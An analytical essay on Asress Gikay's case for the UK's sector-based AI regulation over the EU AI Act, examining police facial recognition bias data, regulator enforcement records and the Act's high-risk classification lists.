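# Asress Adimi Gikay on the UK's AI white paper and the EU AI Act

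## Who Gikay is and the two regulatory models he compares

Asress Adimi Gikay is a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, where his post as a senior lecturer covers law, AI and disruptive innovation. Since 2023 he has argued that Britain should leave AI to the regulators that already oversee each industry, and tighten the rules as evidence of harm comes in, instead of copying the European Union's single comprehensive law. His degrees are all in law: a first degree from Addis Ababa University in 2008, two master's degrees in business and comparative law, a doctorate from Central European University in 2016 and a PhD from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa in 2020, according to the biography in his *How the UK is getting AI regulation right* (2023). He worked on data protection and facial recognition before turning to AI regulation. The earliest items on his staff profile, Brunel University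 London's *Dr Asress Gikay*, are blog posts on consent to facial recognition in schools (December 2021) and on cookie banners (January 2022). A month later he reported that most of 50 well-known websites he had checked were gathering visitors' data illegally. By November 2022 he was arguing against a total ban on police use of facial recognition, a position he still holds.

His main writings on AI regulation are:

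- 2 June 2023, EU Law Analysis (a legal blog): Gikay's *The UK's pro-innovation AI regulatory framework is a step in the right direction*
- 8 June 2023, The Conversation: *How the UK is getting AI regulation right*, much the same case for general readers
- 24 December 2023, the Guardian: a column backing facial recognition against serious crime but not for minor offences
- 29 June 2024, International Journal of Law and Information Technology: Gikay's *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism* (2024), the full academic version
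- 13 September 2024, EUobserver: *Where EU efforts to regulate AI fall short*
- September 2025, EU Law Analysis: a later post on AI regulation
- 12 January 2026, Home Office consultation: Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), on police use of biometrics

Gikay's two pieces from June 2023 compare a UK policy document with a draft of the EU AI Act. The EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024, about two weeks before his journal article appeared, and amended it in July 2026.

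### The UK white paper

The UK Government presented its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, to Parliament on 29 March 2023. A white paper sets out what a government plans to do and has no legal force, so this one placed no new obligations on companies.

The UK approach starts with existing law. A lender whose scoring software offers worse terms to one ethnic group may breach the Equality Act 2010, and data protection law requires the lender to process applicants' data fairly. Product safety law may cover a toy or a medical device that contains AI. The government admitted that existing law leaves gaps. For example, it could not say whether consumer law gives enough protection to people who buy AI-based services, or how far civil claims for damages would make up for any shortfall.

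On top of existing law the government set out five principles, which each regulator would apply in its own field:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and securely through its whole life, with continual checks for new risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when and why an organisation uses AI, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
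- Fairness: a system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for the system at each stage of its supply and use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision or outcome, where appropriate.

The last of these is weaker than it sounds, because the government stated that its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. A person with a complaint about an AI decision would have the same legal remedies as before.

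Regulators would work out what the principles mean in practice. The government declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies, arguing that risk depends on use: software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless even inside critical infrastructure, and a clothing shop's chatbot needs lighter rules than a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. In one worked example, a fictional recruitment company uses software to shortlist job applicants. Under the white paper, the equality regulator, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies would be encouraged to write joint guidance for such companies, which might cover what to disclose, how to test for bias and how a rejected applicant can complain.

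At first, the government would only encourage regulators to apply the principles. It expected to add a statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", but said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without one. The duty would only require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, which means showing that they had taken them into account. A regulator could still consider a principle and decide that its sector needed no action. Some regulators had already told the government they worried that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all.

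This duty would have bound regulators and left companies where they were. Gikay illustrates the gap with the fairness principle. A public authority must assess how a technology could affect different groups, because the Equality Act imposes a Public Sector Equality Duty on it. A private company has no such duty and can skip the assessment. (The Act's ban on discrimination itself still applies to the company. What it escapes is the obligation to check beforehand.)

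The government also proposed a set of central functions to coordinate regulators, which it would at first run itself. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks that no regulator covers and try to resolve conflicts between regulators' readings of the principles. They would also support sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. The government ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing regulators. Gikay calls this part of the plan a "central coordinating body", which suggests something firmer than the white paper's description of support for regulators and its promise not to interfere with their independence. He calls the whole arrangement "semi-sectoral" because every sector shares the principles and each regulator applies them in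 its own way.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Most of its duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties. A British company that sells an AI system in the EU has the same duties as an EU provider, and the Act also applies to companies abroad when people in the EU use their systems' output.

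Article 5 prohibits certain practices outright. The 2024 text has eight:

- manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive means so that they come to significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will offend solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images
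- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to sort people by traits such as race, religion or political opinion
- using live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement

Gikay's 2023 pieces describe the last item simply as a ban on facial recognition in public, but the adopted provision is narrower. Police may still use the technology to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that permits it and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 (KAN, *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, 2024). In July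 2026, the European Union's amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

Below the prohibitions come high-risk AI systems, which are legal but subject to strict requirements. A system can get this status in two ways.

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act is by its use. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; access to essential services such as credit and public benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas falls under the annex only if its particular use is listed. Even then, a provider can conclude that the system poses no significant risk because, for example, it only performs a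 narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document that conclusion, and the exemption is never available for a system that profiles individuals. The European Commission can add uses to the list by delegated act, but only within the eight areas and only where the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

The other route to high-risk status is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. In the 2024 text, these laws cover machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, among other things. Cars, aircraft, ships and trains are in a separate part of the annex, and the legislators left almost everything about them to the transport laws. Only a handful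 of the Act's articles apply to them in the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked. The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so that a component whose sole purpose is convenience, automation or better performance no longer counts as serving a safety function, even inside a regulated product.

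The Act also imposes transparency duties, which can apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, sound and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The law firm COBALT (2026) points out that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite delays to other parts of the Act.

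The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released under open licences are exempt from some of these duties. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

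Gikay wrote in June 2023 that a single authority in each member state would oversee the AI Act's rules. The Act as adopted is less centralised. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, but financial supervisors normally handle the AI that banks use in their regulated services, and the bodies that already regulate toys or medical devices normally handle the AI inside them. The Commission supervises general-purpose models. The EU therefore applies one set of rules through many regulators, some of them sector regulators like those the white paper relies on.

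### What high-risk status requires of a provider

The fictional recruitment company uses software that filters job applications, which is on the Annex III list. The software does not qualify for the exemption, because evaluating candidates from their personal data is profiling. Its supplier would therefore have many requirements to meet before selling it in the EU, whereas in Britain the company would wait for guidance.

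The supplier must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them and testing the result. It must check its training and testing data for gaps, and for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. It must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance, and build automatic logging into the system. It must give the employer who buys the software instructions that state how accurate the software is and where it is likely to go wrong. A human overseer must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must suit its purpose, and the supplier needs a quality management system that covers all these requirements.

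The provider must then complete a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, it does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an outside body, and Annex I products go through the assessment required by their own product law. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark (which shows that a product meets EU rules) and, for most Annex III systems, enters the system in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor performance, correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and report serious incidents. A provider that fails in these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

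As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. The amending law postponed them by 16 months for Annex III uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I products, to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. In the law's preamble, the legislators say they delayed the duties because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late and compliance had become a heavier burden than they had expected. All of Gikay's comparisons with this heaviest part of the EU model have therefore been with written rules that are still untested in practice.

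Gikay prefers the UK model because he thinks sector regulators applying flexible principles can balance the risks and benefits of AI better than one comprehensive law can. But he thinks the model will fail unless the law requires those regulators to enforce the principles.

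## Why he defended the UK white paper, and on what conditions

Gikay first defended the white paper in June 2023 and supplied a theory for it a year later. In his journal article, Gikay calls the UK approach incrementalism, an idea he takes from Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued in 1959 that policymakers who face a complex problem should move in small steps, because they have neither the information nor the mental capacity to work out a complete solution in advance. Legal scholars have since applied the idea to financial regulation after the 2008 crisis and to environmental deadlines. Gikay thinks it is also the better method for AI, as long as nobody knows how bad the harms are or how often they happen. His version has four parts:

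- Sectoral regulation: each industry's regulator makes the rules for AI in its own field.
- Reliance on existing law: regulators add only what is missing. Data protection law already gives a borrower a right to an explanation of an automated credit decision, for example, but the developer of the scoring software may not have kept the records that an explanation needs. A regulator could use the transparency principle to require them.
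- Evidence: regulators tighten or loosen rules in response to actual harm, as opposed to harm that people fear.
- Adaptability: they can do this quickly, without a long passage through Parliament.

Regulating in small steps only helps if someone monitors the effects of each step and has the power to take the next. In a study Gikay cites, Antonio Franco and colleagues similarly concluded that extending existing EU law to cover nanomaterials could work, provided that legislators made the necessary amendments.

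In the June 2023 articles, Gikay does not use the word "incrementalism", but he defends the white paper on much the same grounds. He argues that it lets regulators act on relevant evidence and leaves AI to regulators who know their industries, and that principles that are not in statute can change quickly.

### Is police facial recognition biased?

Gikay's example of irrelevant evidence comes from facial recognition. Researchers had found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph performed poorly on darker-skinned women, and campaigners cited this to support banning British police from using live facial recognition (LFR). Gikay replied that police software differs because the police test it rigorously and use it under strict legal requirements.

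He is right that the finding does not transfer, because sorting faces into two categories is a different task from comparing a face with a watchlist, and software can be bad at one and good at the other. But this does not show how well the police software works. Gikay also wrote that June that nobody had reported a considerable risk of inaccuracy in British police use. His own 2024 article contradicts this by citing Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray's independent review of six Metropolitan Police deployments between 2016 and 2019, which put the success rate at 19%.

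Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, had already reported a direct test of newer police software in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). The test covered the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Gikay (2025) relies heavily on this test in *Policing Facial Recognition*.

In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly hired extras plus some police cadets, passed the cameras about 4,000 times for Mansfield's team at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The team later ran the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteers were not on this list, so any match was false. The list was roughly 20 times as long as any the police had used, which made errors common enough to study.

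Gikay accurately describes the volunteers as embedded in an estimated crowd of 130,000, but the count of errors excludes the crowd. Mansfield disregarded matches of passers-by because there was no way to tell which were correct.

The software scores each comparison between 0 and 1 and raises an alert only if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the police. These are the numbers of volunteers whom it falsely matched at least once:

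| Threshold | Asian (98 volunteers) | Black (111) | White (170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance at the two lowest thresholds and none from 0.60 upwards, and recommended using 0.60 or above. Gikay writes that the NPL recommended 0.64, the setting the Metropolitan Police now uses. His account overstates how closely the force is following the test. He also says there was no ethnic disparity in accuracy at 0.64, which is true only of false matches. Accuracy also depends on how often the software recognises people who are on the list, and Mansfield broke that rate down by ethnicity only at 0.60. At that threshold, the software recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p =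 0.051).

Fussey and Murray object that the result at 0.64 shows very little, because there were no false matches at that setting to compare between ethnic groups. They conclude that the NPL had not adequately tested the system at 0.64. They compare the result to the claim that most car accidents happen close to home, which is true mainly because most driving happens there.

The objection is half right. The analogy fails because the volunteers made the same 4,000 passes at every threshold, whereas people do less of their driving far from home. Zero errors in 4,000 passes against an enormous watchlist is good evidence that errors at 0.64 are rare, but it is no evidence about whom they affect. In Mansfield's own tests on still photographs, with the same matching software and volunteers, one Black woman scored above 0.64 against a stranger's picture, which shows that such errors can happen.

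Gikay answers that the gap between Black and white volunteers shrank steadily as the threshold rose, from 22 against 3 to 11 against 0, then 4 against 0, and then disappeared. He therefore thinks it reasonable to conclude that the software works well at a threshold of 0.64. He adds that nobody can insist on removing bias completely, and that even the EU AI Act requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

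But the gap shrank because all errors became rarer. Black volunteers were 22 of the 33 people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56, 11 of 15 at 0.58 and 4 of 6 at 0.60, so their share hardly changed. (With slightly looser face-detection settings at 0.60, they were 3 of 7.) A higher threshold protects Black passers-by by reducing false matches for everyone, but it does not spread the remaining errors evenly across groups. Mansfield warned that settings which allow more false alerts are likely to produce them disproportionately among Black and Asian people.

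#### What happened on the street

Gikay notes that in live use the Metropolitan Police misidentified eight people between January and August 2025 and arrested none of them. He acknowledges that nobody had studied their ethnicity, but infers that with so few cases any disparity is "likely negligible".

Five weeks later the force published its annual report. LFR had scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. It had falsely flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten were Black.

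The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was 40%, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of ten about once in 80 times. The result stops being significant at the usual 5% level only if the share was close to half. The share may well have been above London's average. The London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) cites research by the Green politician Zoë Garbett, which found that over half of deployments were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the city as a whole. But that is far from showing that half the people scanned were Black.

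Gikay's inference holds for the total burden of these errors on Black Londoners, which is small because there were only ten false alerts in three million scans. But it fails for how the errors are distributed. A small total doesn't show that the errors fall evenly, and the figures that came out after his post suggest that they fall unevenly.

He would probably say that false alerts are the wrong thing to count. In the 2024 article he argues that what matters is whether errors lead to harm. He says that British police wrongly arrested nobody misidentified by LFR in the seven years to the end of 2023, because officers check each alert before acting. This is a fair reply to people who quote only error rates, but it sets a high bar for harm. Officers stopped Shaun Thompson in February 2024 after a false match, and he told the BBC it was "intimidating" and "aggressive". Gikay mentions a pending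 legal action over prolonged police engagement with a misidentified man, and notes that the official record does not count it as a false arrest. A regulator that waited for wrongful arrests would get no evidence from such a case.

#### Other forces, other software

The claim that British police test their software rigorously is harder to defend outside London. Essex Police, which uses software from a different company, Corsight, paused LFR after a study found that the software was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. University of Cambridge researchers had recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a deployment. The software found only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial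 recognition cameras*. The force described the problem as possible bias in correct identifications. Unlike the false matches in London, this fault made a wanted white person more likely to walk past unnoticed.

The evidence on Corsight conflicts. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested the product on the material it had collected in 2022 and, da Costa reports in *Essex Police Pauses Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias Concerns*, found no bias. Both results could be correct, since one comes from a live deployment in Essex and the other from recordings made elsewhere. Essex Police updated the software, revised its policies and was ready to resume deploying facial recognition by 20 March 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026).

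The information Essex had when it bought the system is more awkward for Gikay. The supplier gave Essex Police a US government test of Corsight's algorithm during procurement, according to the force's equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026). The Cambridge researchers did their work when the cameras were already in use. The NPL also found bias in the software that police use to search stored images after a crime, and the government has asked the police inspectorate to investigate, according to *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*.

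Under Gikay's own rule, this evidence does not show that the Metropolitan Police's software is biased, because it concerns different products. For the same reason, he cannot use the NPL's good result for NEC to vouch for British police software in general. Each system needs its own test, and his principle would be stronger if he said who must run that test and whether they must do so before the system is first deployed.

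### One weak regulator or many

Gikay favours sector regulators partly for their expertise. A transport regulator understands vehicles and a financial regulator understands lending, so each is better placed to judge AI in its field. He contrasts this approach with Andrew Tutt's proposal for a single American agency for algorithms, modelled on the one that approves medicines. He also argues that if an industry captures a single regulator, or that regulator adopts a bad enforcement policy, everyone suffers at once. With many regulators, some may do better than others.

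His example of such a failure is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in every industry. In another June 2023 post, Gikay counted 35,558 complaints to the ICO in 2021–22 and 27,130 in the first three quarters of 2022–23. These 62,688 complaints led to 59 fines, about one per thousand. The ratio is crude because many complaints lack evidence and one fine can cover many people. His details about individual companies are more damaging. The ICO acknowledged more than 25 breaches by Google UK in 2022–23 and 20 by Meta, and in each case only advised the company to comply.

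This probably doesn't count against having one regulator. Gikay compares the ICO with its counterparts abroad. The Italian authority imposed 228 fines between 2018 and 2021, while the ICO imposed about 50 between 2018 and 2022. (He does not explain how that fits with 59 in the two years to 2023.) The French authority fined Google €150 million and Meta €60 million in 2021 over their use of cookies, and the companies then changed their practices in Britain as well, without any threat from the ICO. But the French and Italian authorities are also single regulators that cover every industry, and they were applying much the same law. They differed from the ICO in how willing they were to punish. In that post, Gikay himself blames the ICO's policy of cooperating with companies and calls for a new policy, not for breaking up the regulator.

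Splitting the work among several regulators does not guarantee enforcement either. Gikay's 2024 article describes American privacy law, which has separate statutes for areas such as video rental records, driver's licences and credit reports, and several agencies to enforce them. He considers it a poor model, partly because enforcement is weak. He thinks the UK can avoid the same result because it is designing its system deliberately, with common principles and a coordinating body, whereas the American system developed by accident.

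The part of his argument that survives is that having separate regulators limits the damage when one fails. A failing medicines regulator would not weaken the regulation of aircraft. This has some value, though it would do little for patients. The white paper also would not have reduced dependence on the ICO very much, since the ICO would remain in charge wherever an AI system uses personal data.

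Regulators also need money for expertise. In *What's the rush*, Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023) complained that most government money for AI was going to research and industrial policy, including £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, while the regulators expected to write the guidance were short of resources. In a longer critique of the white paper, he added that some fields have no sector regulator. His main example is the public sector, where no specific regulator oversees how government bodies use AI and the ICO lacks expertise in public purchasing. He proposed a new authority that would initially have to approve every public-sector AI project. Gikay has a partial answer in the equality duty, which already binds public bodies. But that duty covers discrimination, so it would not help a council that had bought a system it did not understand and that worked equally badly for everyone.

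### Can binding principles stay flexible?

Gikay also argued that keeping the principles out of statute would let the UK respond faster to new risks. These will keep appearing because developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system, and some systems change as they learn. The government could amend the principles, and regulators could reinterpret them, without waiting for Parliament. He thought a regulator could even use the principles to impose what amounts to a ban, for example on an unexplainable system that might harm society.

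But in the same articles he said that the framework would fail without enforcement. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Clearview AI, he wrote, have no incentive to follow guidelines that nobody can enforce. Across the two articles he sets these conditions:

- A statute must oblige regulators to implement and enforce the principles.
- Regulators must be able to take action against companies, including by fining them.
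- People must be able to seek compensation for harm and to compel compliance with guidelines.
- Regulators must consult the coordinating body when they issue guidance. Its opinions need not bind them, but on some matters they should have to ask for one. Otherwise the regulators for transport, insurance and data protection could give the maker of a self-driving car conflicting instructions.

This is much more than the "due regard" duty that the government had in mind.

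Gikay argues that regulation would remain flexible because the statute would contain only the essence of the principles and regulators would still decide how to apply them. Some flexibility would clearly remain, since a regulator could still set stricter requirements for a medical chatbot than for a shop's, and could revise its guidance when products change.

The speed is harder to keep. Parliament would have to pass the statute, which would cause the delay he wanted to avoid, though only once. Compulsory consultation would slow down each new piece of guidance. A company that can be fined for unfairness needs to know beforehand what unfairness means, so regulators would have to write more precise rules, which take longer to draft and replace. If individuals could sue, judges would decide what the principles require, and a regulator could not loosen a standard simply by rewriting its guidance.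 Amending the principles without Parliament also weakens democratic control, which hardly mattered while they were advisory but would matter a good deal once breaking them led to fines.

By 2024 Gikay had changed his position on this point. In the journal article, he writes that the government's non-statutory approach "takes flexibility to the extreme", and proposes a middle way in which ministers would set the rules through secondary legislation, which is binding law made under powers that an Act of Parliament gives them. He favours this because Parliament has only limited scrutiny of such rules, so ministers can change them faster. This is a better answer than his 2023 one, but it means giving up the claim that staying outside statute was itself an advantage. It also allows ministers to weaken the rules as quickly as they can strengthen them.

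### Does Britain need to lead?

On 7 June 2023, the day before Gikay's article appeared in The Conversation, the same site published a much less favourable one by Sanchez-Graells (2023), *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was hoping to persuade the United States that Britain should lead on global AI rules. Sanchez-Graells thought other countries had little reason to agree, because the EU was about to finish its AI Act, Japan had adopted a principles-based approach in 2019, and even the ICO had criticised the white paper. He also suspected that a government promoting "British AI" wanted global standards that would suit its own industry. He argued that Britain should first protect its own public from harms such as algorithmic discrimination, starting with a serious revision of the white paper.

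Gikay answered in 2024 that it is unclear why the UK should want to lead in regulation. The EU will in practice impose its rules on other countries anyway, and Britain has no comparative advantage in setting standards. It could lead in innovation, but badly balanced rules would hold that back. Companies that sell only in Britain would benefit from more flexible rules, and those that sell in the EU would adjust to the EU's.

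That deals with Sunak's ambition, but Sanchez-Graells had raised it mainly to argue that protection at home was weak, and a country that doesn't want to lead can still protect its people badly. The two men are closer on this than their papers' titles suggest. Both think that unenforceable principles are inadequate and that "due regard" is too weak. Gikay thinks a statute and a stronger coordinating body can repair the white paper, while Sanchez-Graells wants new legislation and, at least for the public sector, a new regulator.

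Gikay's answer is also in tension with what he wrote a year earlier. In June 2023 he said that Britain must align its framework with regulation elsewhere, "especially the EU", to strengthen its position as a leader, and he expected better enforcement and coordination to give businesses more legal certainty. In 2024 he accepts that exporters may have to follow two sets of rules, and relies on regulators' guidance to reduce the uncertainty. By then he had decided that the EU's way of classifying risk was a mistake that Britain should avoid, and the article does not repeat his call for alignment. He could consistently have argued that Britain should not try to lead and should therefore follow the EU where it can.

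## His case against the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

By 2024 Gikay was criticising the EU AI Act for what he called compartmentalised risk classification. Under the Act, a system that fits neither Annex III nor the product laws in Annex I is not high-risk, however much harm it could do. In his journal article, Gikay argues that such a closed list misses dangerous uses and burdens harmless systems that fall into a listed category. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both depend on where and how people use a system, which a list mostly leaves out.

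Misclassification matters because high-risk status is expensive. Gikay puts the cost of compliance, including the conformity assessment and a quality management system, at between €193,000 and €330,000, which could be too much for a start-up. He takes the range from a 2022 paper by CECIMO, the association of European machine-tool makers. The same range appears in a 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, where it covers only the cost of setting up a quality management system from nothing. A company that already runs one, as makers of medical devices must, would pay much less for that part. The range is therefore an early estimate for a newcomer, not a typical cost. The amending law of July 2026 also lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which the 2024 text allowed only for the very smallest.

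### Dangerous uses that the list misses

Gikay's main example of a high-risk use missing from the list is software that forecasts migration. A government could use the forecasts to prepare for new arrivals, or to intercept them at sea. The software can work from data about conflicts, displacement and natural disasters, without any personal data, so data protection law would not help the people it affects. Gikay thinks they would also struggle to prove an interference with their private lives. The Commission's 2021 draft listed tools that assess the risk posed by an individual migrant, but not forecasts about a whole region. Parliament proposed adding forecasts of migration trends, but the final text omits them.

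The adopted Act supports his point. It lists four uses under its migration heading, all concerning individuals: lie detectors and similar tools, assessments of the risk a traveller poses, help with examining asylum and visa applications, and systems that identify people. Brunel University London's press release about the article, *New study*, quotes Gikay making a much broader claim, that AI systems used in migration and border management are "currently not considered high-risk systems". That is wrong for the four listed uses, and his own article names migration among the Act's eight headings.

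He makes a similar argument about the software that banks use to detect money laundering, which could single out customers by race, religion or origin. Annex III covers profiling by the police, or on their behalf, in criminal investigations. Gikay argues that a bank looking for launderers is meeting its own legal duty to report suspicious transactions, though someone could argue that it is working on behalf of the police. The final text supports him again. Its preamble states that even the state units that analyse banks' reports are not using AI for law enforcement when they do this as an administrative task. The entry on credit scoring also excludes software that detects financial fraud.

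But these gaps were political choices, whereas Gikay blames them on a lack of foresight or a misjudgement of the risk. Parliament had included migration forecasting in its draft, and the legislators had thought about financial crime carefully enough to write exclusions for it. A general principle might have covered both uses, but legislators who wanted to exempt them could have written exemptions from the principle too.

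Gikay also mentions software that audits a company's expenses, and compares its danger to the Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to the prosecution of more than 700 branch managers. That system, Horizon, was conventional accounting software, so an AI law would not have covered it, however the law defined high risk.

The worry that fixed categories may not keep pace with new uses of AI doesn't depend on these examples. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* (2026) makes the same point.

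### The delivery robot and product-safety law

Gikay traces the closed lists to EU product-safety law. The Commission did not want to disrupt the separate laws for products such as toys and lifts, so it gave high-risk status to AI in products that already needed an outside assessment. Those laws do not cover software that evaluates borrowers or job applicants, so the Commission added Annex III as a workaround. In Gikay's view, the EU now protects human rights with a method designed to prevent injuries. He thinks Britain could make the same mistake, because it kept its own versions of some of these product laws after Brexit.

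This explains Annex I well, but not why Annex III is closed, since nothing in product law prevented the legislators from adding a general clause to it. A likelier reason is that providers have to finish a conformity assessment before selling a system, so they need to know in advance whether they must do one.

His example of over-regulation is a delivery robot. In a warehouse it follows fixed routes and meets few surprises, while on a city street it can collide with cars and people. Gikay complains that the Act ignores this difference and classifies the robot by technicalities such as seats, wheels and speed. His three cases work out as follows:

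| Robot | Product law | AI Act duties in the 2024 text | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat, two or three wheels | Two- and three-wheeler law | Almost none directly | Almost none directly |
| Seat, four wheels, faster than 25 km/h | Motor vehicle law | Almost none directly | Almost none directly |
| Other designs | Machinery Regulation | All high-risk duties, if the robot needs outside assessment | Almost none directly; equivalent rules due in machinery law |

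Gikay overlooks Article 2(2) of the Act, which exempts AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I from most of the Act's provisions. Both vehicle laws are listed in Section B. A robot that counted as a motor vehicle could be classified as high-risk, but its maker would have none of the duties he describes. The Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under the vehicle laws.

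Delivery robots rarely have seats, though, so most of them count as machinery. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), makers can assess most machines themselves. They need an outside assessment for a few types, including machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A robot that has learned to recognise pedestrians and brakes when it detects one could fall into this group, although it is debatable whether the phrase covers software that stops learning before sale. A robot that plans its route with AI but uses a conventional laser scanner to stop would not.

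Gikay is right that where a robot is used doesn't affect whether it is high-risk. Under the 2024 text, a robot with a learned braking system would be high-risk both in the warehouse and on the street, and one with a conventional scanner would be high-risk in neither. But the distinction is less arbitrary than he suggests, because the test is whether people's safety depends on learned software. The setting also affects how much work the provider has to do. The provider must assess the risks of the robot's intended purpose and of foreseeable misuse, and there are fewer of these if the robot is sold only for closed warehouses. That restriction would reduce the cost of documentation and quality management much less than the work of assessing risks.

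In July 2026 the legislators conceded part of his point. They moved machinery to Section B, so the Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match those for high-risk AI and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should then, in principle, need one conformity assessment instead of two. In the preamble to the amending law, the legislators also acknowledged that the old definition of a safety component risked extending high-risk status "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The Commission's requirements will determine whether the rules for warehouse robots are lighter than those for street robots.

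### Why he thinks the Act cannot correct itself

The Commission can add uses to Annex III or remove them by delegated act. Gikay criticises the limit on this power, which lets it add uses only within the annex's eight headings. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. He thinks generative AI could cause harm faster than that, and that the Commission may lack the political will to act.

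The limit to eight headings is a problem for a tool such as the expenses auditor, which does not clearly fit any of them. But migration is already a heading, so the Commission could add migration forecasting whenever it judged the risk to be as great as that of the uses already listed. Six months is also not slow compared with Gikay's alternative, in which courts would settle disputes about what is high-risk. His point about political will is stronger, because the Act requires the Commission to review the list every year but not to change it.

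Article 6(3) also lets providers exempt an Annex III system if they judge that it poses no significant risk. The exemptions cover systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work, improve work a human has already finished, or flag departures from earlier decision patterns. Gikay says these exemptions are too limited to make the Act flexible. He also cites Amnesty International's warning that they are a "dangerous loophole" because they let companies assess their own risks. Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law site, likewise warned that dangerous systems could escape regulation this way.

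These complaints conflict, since wider exemptions would make the loophole bigger. The complaint about self-assessment also applies to Gikay's own proposal, under which companies would usually be the first to judge whether their systems were high-risk. The Act at least requires a provider that claims an exemption to register the system in an EU database, a duty the European Union simplified but kept in 2026.

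His warehouse robot example is a better argument than either of these. Delegated acts under Article 7 and the exemptions in Article 6(3) apply only to Annex III, so neither could have helped a product wrongly classified under Annex I. The amending law partly fills this gap by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which of the Act's requirements it will relax for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

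### A general principle instead of a list

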